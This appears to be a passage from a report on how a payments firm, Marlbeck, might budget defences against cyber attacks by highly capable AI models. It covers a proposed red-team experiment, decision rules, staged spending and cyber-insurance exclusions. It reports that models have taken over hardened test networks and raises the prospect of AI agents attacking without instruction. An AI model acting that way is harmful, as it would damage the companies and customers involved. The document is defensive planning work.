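| Aiding recovery | Rebuilding machines, replacing credentials, using AI to reconstruct the attack | One real case, at Hugging Face |
| Untested here | Decoys, offline backups, two-person approval, one-way links | No direct evidence from these cases or experiments |

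Code scanning belongs mainly in the first row, although the evidence for it is of flaws removed rather than attacks stopped. Human review worked when the open-source maintainer refused the malicious code, but AISI warns that it sometimes succeeded only narrowly and depended on people being alert.

A defence can be strong even if it hasn't been tested. Marlbeck doesn't need an experiment to know that no model can delete files from a disk sitting on a shelf. But it doesn't know whether its staff could restore a correct ledger from that disk while a capable model was still attacking its systems. The defences that matter most in the extreme case therefore have the least direct evidence behind them.

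### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A better experiment would vary one defence at a time. Testers could build eight versions of one company network, covering every combination of three choices: good or poor basic security, a divided or open layout, and a human security team or none. This would separate the effect of passwords from the effect of layout, which the existing experiments cannot do.

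Several other conditions would make the result useful to a company like Marlbeck:

- The attacker should be the strongest model available, with a generous budget and no connection to the internet.
- The team should not know when the attack will start, since a real one gives no 30-minute warning.
- The network should process imitation payments throughout, and a team that stopped them all should not count as having won.
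- Some runs should begin outside the network and others from a foothold inside it.

Running each of the eight versions 20 times would take 160 runs. Model fees would come to about $27,000, at the $168 per run that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed for Zero Energy. Staff would cost far more, because half the runs need a security team and a single run could last 15 hours or longer. Even if the model failed all 20 runs of a version, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, so the testers might need more runs of the best-defended version.

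If good basic security and a divided network cut the model's successes from nearly every run to one in 20, the agencies would be right about that model. If it still took over most of the networks that had all three protections, the pessimists would be right, and Marlbeck should spend more of its money on recovery. If the outcome depended mainly on the security team, a night shift might help more than any new equipment. After each takeover, the testers could also check whether the team can rebuild the payment records from offline backups within 48 hours, which would begin to fill the largest gap in the evidence.

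## How to spend when the odds are unknown

Marlbeck's directors have to set next year's budget before anyone runs such an experiment. They have no agreed probability that a highly capable model will attack, and decision theorists disagree about how to choose in that position. Some argue that people should give every case a probability, however rough, and pick the option with the lowest expected cost. Others think a probability unsupported by evidence can mislead, and offer rules that work without one.

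Suppose the directors have narrowed their plans to three:

- basics, at £1m a year, which means faster patching, better logins and tested backups;
- isolation, at £5m a year, which adds a separate network, separate administrators and a standby site for the crown jewels;
- a full rebuild, at £20m a year, which replaces almost every system in the company.

The cost of equipment is spread over its working life in these prices, so Marlbeck can add them to a year's expected losses. The losses for basics are the assessor's earlier figures for attacks on the ledger and backups. The lower losses for the other plans are invented estimates of what would remain after the extra protection. Each cell shows the price plus the expected loss, in millions of pounds.

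| Plan | Assisted | Autonomous | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basics | 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 | 1 + 18 = 19 | 1 + 72 = 73 |
| Isolation | 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 20 = 25 |
| Full rebuild | 20 + 0.2 = 20.2 | 20 + 2 = 22 | 20 + 8 = 28 |

At these figures, the full rebuild costs more than isolation in every case, so it is the worse choice whatever the probabilities. The directors have to choose between basics and isolation.

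### Expected cost and the worst case

Savage (1972) gives the classic defence of expected cost in *The Foundations of Statistics*. He shows that anyone who follows a few rules of consistent choice acts as though they had a probability for every case and a value for every outcome. These probabilities are personal, so the directors can have them without any record of past attacks.

The directors considered two sets of probabilities earlier. With 80% for the assisted case, 18% for the autonomous and 2% for the extreme, basics and isolation cost almost the same on average, at £6.64m and £6.70m. With 60%, 30% and 10%, basics cost £14.3m and isolation £8.8m. Savage's argument is a reason for the directors to be consistent, but it gives them no basis for choosing between the two sets.

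In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Wald developed a rule that needs no probabilities. The decision-maker works out the most each option could cost and chooses the one with the lowest maximum. The rule, which Wald took from game theory, assumes the worst case will happen, as if an opponent had chosen it. Marlbeck's maximum costs are £73m for basics, £25m for isolation and £28m for the rebuild, so under this rule it would choose isolation.

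Planning against an opponent makes some sense in security because attackers look for the weakest point, but they don't decide how capable the next model will be. The rule also ignores everything except the worst case. If a successful attack cost £60m instead of £30m, the rebuild would cost £36m in the extreme case and isolation would cost £45m. Marlbeck would then have to choose the rebuild even if its directors thought the extreme case had a one in a million chance, and the rebuild would cost £14.4m a year more than isolation if only the assisted case came true.

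### Minimax regret

A less pessimistic rule goes back to Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, a response to Wald's work. Regret is the gap between what an option costs in a given case and what the cheapest option would have cost in the same case. Under minimax regret, the decision-maker chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In millions of pounds, Marlbeck's regrets are:

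| Plan | Assisted | Autonomous | Extreme | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basics | 0 | 9 | 48 | 48 |
| Isolation | 3.3 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Full rebuild | 18 | 12 | 3 | 18 |

If Marlbeck isolates its most critical assets and faces only today's gangs with better tools, it will have overspent by £3.3m. If it takes only basic precautions and the extreme case occurs, it will be £48m worse off. Even a director who doubts the threat might accept the risk of overspending to avoid the larger loss.

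A drawback of the rule is that an option nobody wants can change the result. Suppose a successful attack would cost £75m. With all three plans on the list, isolation has a largest regret of £15m and the rebuild £16.5m, so isolation wins. If the directors cross out basics, the cheapest plan, they no longer compare the rebuild with it. The rebuild's largest regret then falls to £14.25m and it wins, although neither plan has changed. Marlbeck should therefore settle its list before doing the sums, and be suspicious of a manager who wants to add a plan that nobody would choose.

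### A threshold in place of a forecast

The directors can also ask how likely the worse cases would have to be before isolation became cheaper on average. Isolation costs £3.3m more than basics in the assisted case and £9m less in the autonomous case. If only those two cases are possible, isolation is cheaper on average when the probability of the autonomous case is above 3.3 ÷ (3.3 + 9), or about 27%. If only the assisted and extreme cases are possible, isolation saves £48m in the extreme case and the threshold falls to about 6%.

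Directors only have to decide whether the chance of the autonomous case is above 27%, which is easier than forecasting it. A director who puts it at 40% and one who puts it at 90% can both vote for isolation without settling their disagreement. Models have already taken over a hardened, unwatched network in a test, so a director who puts the chance below 27% mostly has to argue that nobody will use such a model against Marlbeck next year. The company can test that claim by looking for evidence about attackers' access and motives.

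### Robust decision making

The threshold still depends on the loss figures, which could be wrong too. Robust decision making tests a plan against many errors at once. Lempert and Popper trace it to RAND in the early 1990s, where they were separately studying climate change and eastern Europe's move to market economies, while their colleague Steve Bankes worked on how to use imperfect computer models in policy. In 2003, the three set out the approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. They ask which actions today would serve long-term interests across a vast range of plausible futures, rather than what the future will bring.

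Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, warns that relying on predictions can be dangerous when the world is changing fast, and describes using computers to stress-test strategies over many possible futures. Analysts propose a plan, run it under many combinations of assumptions and look for the conditions in which it does badly. Then they improve the plan or find one that fails less often. A robust plan does reasonably well compared with the alternatives whatever happens, though it may not be the best in any single future. Analysts often measure this by regret, which is how far a plan falls short of the best alternative in a given future, but someone still has to decide how much regret is tolerable.

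Marlbeck can do a small version by hand. In the table, the loss from one successful attack varies, all the expected losses scale with it, and the prices of the plans stay the same.

| Loss from one success | Cheapest if assisted | Cheapest if autonomous | Cheapest if extreme | Smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £15m | Basics | Isolation | Isolation | Isolation |
| £30m | Basics | Isolation | Isolation | Isolation |
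| £60m | Basics | Isolation | Full rebuild | Isolation |
| £120m | Basics | Isolation | Full rebuild | Full rebuild |
| £300m | Isolation | Full rebuild | Full rebuild | Full rebuild |

In the last row, every loss is ten times the original estimate. The largest regret is then £621m for basics, £105m for isolation and £12m for the rebuild. The £30m rebuild, which had looked far too expensive, is now the safest choice, even though the assumptions about AI have not changed.

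Isolation has the smallest maximum regret for any loss between about £5m and £78m. Marlbeck's loss could plausibly fall outside that range if its two largest bank clients left. The finance director can work out what those two contracts are worth within a week. That figure would help more in choosing between isolation and the rebuild than another month of debate about the next model.

Another possible error, in how the assessor counts attacks, matters less because isolation is the best choice either way. If the assessor counts only the first successful attack in a year, the largest regret for basics falls from £48m to about £9m, but isolation's remains £3.3m.

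### What to do first

The directors can commit the money in stages. Lempert (2015) recommends adaptive strategies, which change as new information comes in. For Marlbeck, this means starting with work that helps in all three cases, beginning slow projects before they look urgent, and holding back expensive measures until one of its listed trigger events occurs.

| Start | Work at Marlbeck | Reason for the timing |
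|---|---|---|
| This month | Close unneeded remote access, add second login checks, take backups offline, rehearse a rebuild | Cuts losses from ordinary crime as well |
| This quarter | Order the signing module, design the separate network, agree new procedures with the banks | Takes longer than the likely warning |
| After a trigger event | Finish the standby site, put an engineer on site every night | Costs a lot each year and takes weeks or less once the plans are ready |
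| After a new loss estimate above £78m | Plan the full rebuild | Makes sense only if the company has much more to lose |

Part of the reason to spend early on slow work is to finish it sooner. Suppose £500,000 of design work and deposits now would let Marlbeck finish isolation nine months earlier. In the autonomous case, isolation cuts the expected loss from £18m to £5m a year, a saving of about £1.1m a month, so nine months are worth nearly £10m. The early spending is worthwhile if the chance of the autonomous case is above about 5%, much lower than the 27% needed to justify the whole plan.

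A company that waits for a trigger event before spending may lose the weeks it was supposed to gain if the event only leads to a budget meeting. The directors should therefore approve the later spending in advance and name the person who can release it. Protections against a state with a secret model, such as the signing module and offline backups, belong in the early stages because no trigger would warn of such a model.

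The order of spending should also avoid waste. Marlbeck could reuse the signing module and the offline backups in a rebuilt network, but probably not new equipment for its old office network. Where two measures give similar protection, it should buy the one it could reuse.

### What cyber insurance would pay

Cyber insurance moves some of the cost of an attack to an insurer. In *Cyber insurance unpacked*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Currat, Perry and Yong (2026) divide the usual cover into two kinds. One pays the company's own costs, such as investigators, lost income, data recovery and ransoms. The other pays claims against the company by customers, regulators and others. They cite an estimate that about 99% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents are uninsured.

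Chubb's *Cyber Enterprise Risk Management* (2022), a policy wording for UK companies, gives an idea of the details. If Marlbeck had bought all the relevant cover, its £30m loss might divide as follows:

| Part of the loss | Estimate | What Chubb would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Fees lost while payments stop | £9m | Lost profit after a waiting period |
| Response | £4m | Outside investigators and lawyers, but not ordinary wages |
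| Covering false payments and rebuilding systems | £6m | Restoring data and software; theft cover applies to Marlbeck's own money, which may leave out the banks' |
| Fines and compensation | £5m | Privacy fines where the law allows, and some claims for damages, but generally not penalties promised in a contract |
| Customers who leave | £6m | Lost profit, but only until the policy's indemnity period ends |

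Suppose Marlbeck's policy also pays at most £10m a year, however many attacks there are. In the assisted case, it would cover about a third of the £1.2m expected loss. In the extreme case, with several successful attacks a year, it would cover about 13% of the £72m. Insurance therefore covers the smallest share of the loss in the case that worries the directors most, and a payment wouldn't restore the banks' trust in the ledger.

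Policies may set even lower limits for attacks that hit many companies at once. Insurers fear accumulation, where a single event leads to claims from thousands of customers. Chubb's schedule has separate limits for widespread attacks through zero-days, known flaws and software suppliers, and can require the customer to bear a percentage of the loss. Chubb's *A better way to define and insure systemic cyber events* compares this to how property policies treat floods and earthquakes. The company's *Widespread Events Endorsements* (2021) gives NotPetya as an example. If Marlbeck's limit for a widespread zero-day attack were £3m, it would have to cover at least £27m of a £30m loss itself.

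Other terms bear on Marlbeck's plans too:

- Chubb can pay less when an attacker uses a flaw that the customer has left unpatched, with separate limits that depend on the delay. The same terms cover products that their makers no longer support, so they could apply to Marlbeck's old file server. Westchester's *Cyber Enterprise Risk Management* (2021), from a Chubb company, offers full cover for 45 days after a patch, far longer than the hours the NCSC now recommends. Marlbeck could meet an insurer's terms and still be dangerously slow.
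- Chubb's war exclusion covers a state's cyber attack if it leads another government to use force, for example, but not every attack by a state. Currat and colleagues describe wider exclusions in the Lloyd's of London market, which can apply to state-backed attacks outside a war.
- The policy also excludes outages of payment platforms run by other companies. A shop with this policy probably couldn't claim when Marlbeck failed, and might ask Marlbeck for the money instead.

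These terms come from older wordings, and Marlbeck's own policy may differ. A newer question is whether insurers will exclude AI. Currat and colleagues found in June 2026 that most cyber policies did not yet do so, and quoted the reinsurer Munich Re as seeing no need for broad exclusions. A month earlier, Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) reported that insurers had begun to add exclusions and lower limits for AI-related losses, including in cyber policies. Both reports can be true if the change has started but hasn't reached most customers. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may also narrow cover by changing definitions in the basic policy, so searching the exclusions for the word "AI" isn't enough.

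Many of the new exclusions have little to do with hackers. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings*, reports on a RAND study of US insurers' filings. Standard exclusions available since January apply to physical injury, property damage and harm such as defamation caused by generative AI. They would matter to a company whose chatbot libelled someone, but would not obviously affect a claim for a corrupted ledger. RAND found that some insurers exclude AI losses and others expressly cover them, but the largest group do not mention them, so cover is possible and disputes are likely.

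An exclusion for attacks that use AI would be far more serious. In April, the insurance broker George Grimshaw said that insurers might introduce one, and that Lloyd's could require it across its market, as it had with war exclusions (Garlick, 2026, *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage*). Two other brokers thought the alarm was overdone. The exclusion could also be very broad. Currat and colleagues cite an EU finding that over 80% of phishing emails in late 2024 and early 2025 used AI to some extent, so an insurer that applied the exclusion literally could refuse most claims that began with phishing.

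Insurers also doubt that they could pay for the largest events. Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, reports that the reinsurer considers extreme accumulated cyber losses too large for private companies to bear. Before renewing, Marlbeck should ask its insurer in writing how it would treat a shared zero-day, an attack that used AI, and an intrusion by an AI agent that nobody told to attack. Chubb's wording covers malicious acts and access by an unauthorised "party or individual", and it is unclear whether an intrusion by such an agent would count as either.

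### Whether invented numbers help

The obvious objection to this approach is that the numbers are made up. Directors may forget that figures such as "£3.3m" and "27%" rest on guesses, a mistake they are less likely to make with a red, amber and green ranking, because it looks like an opinion. A manager who wants a particular plan can also adjust a few inputs until that plan comes out best.

The insurers' experience supports the objection. They have claims records that Marlbeck lacks, and three large firms sell them models of catastrophic cyber losses. But Currat and colleagues report that these models can give different results for the same set of policies, and that it is unclear whether the shortage of data makes insurers charge too much or too little. AI has made the claims records even less reliable, and the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass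 Jaw?* suggests that actuaries reconsider their assumptions about how often attacks happen.

People who defend numerical estimates reply that a coloured ranking relies on the same guesses without stating them. Marlbeck's assessor would probably mark the ledger red whether losing it cost £30m or £300m. The rating therefore wouldn't help Marlbeck choose between isolation, which is the better plan at £30m, and the full rebuild, which is better at £300m.

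This reply is right about the loss estimate, but it also exposes a weakness in the 27% threshold, which assumes that isolation would cut the expected loss in the autonomous case from £18m to £5m. Nobody has tested that assumption. If isolation cut the loss only to £12m, it would save just £2m more than basics, and the threshold would rise to about 62%. A director who had voted for isolation because they put the odds of the autonomous case at 40% should then vote against it.

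Marlbeck can guard against false confidence by showing its directors the points at which the choice changes, with the totals in an appendix. The finance director and the head of security should each write down their own inputs before seeing the results. If isolation is the better choice under both sets of inputs, the directors can approve it without resolving the disagreement. Otherwise, they can compare the inputs to see whether the two disagree about the attacker, the loss or the protection. A disagreement about the protection is the easiest to reduce, because Marlbeck can build a small copy of the isolated network and pay someone to attack it before spending the full £5m.
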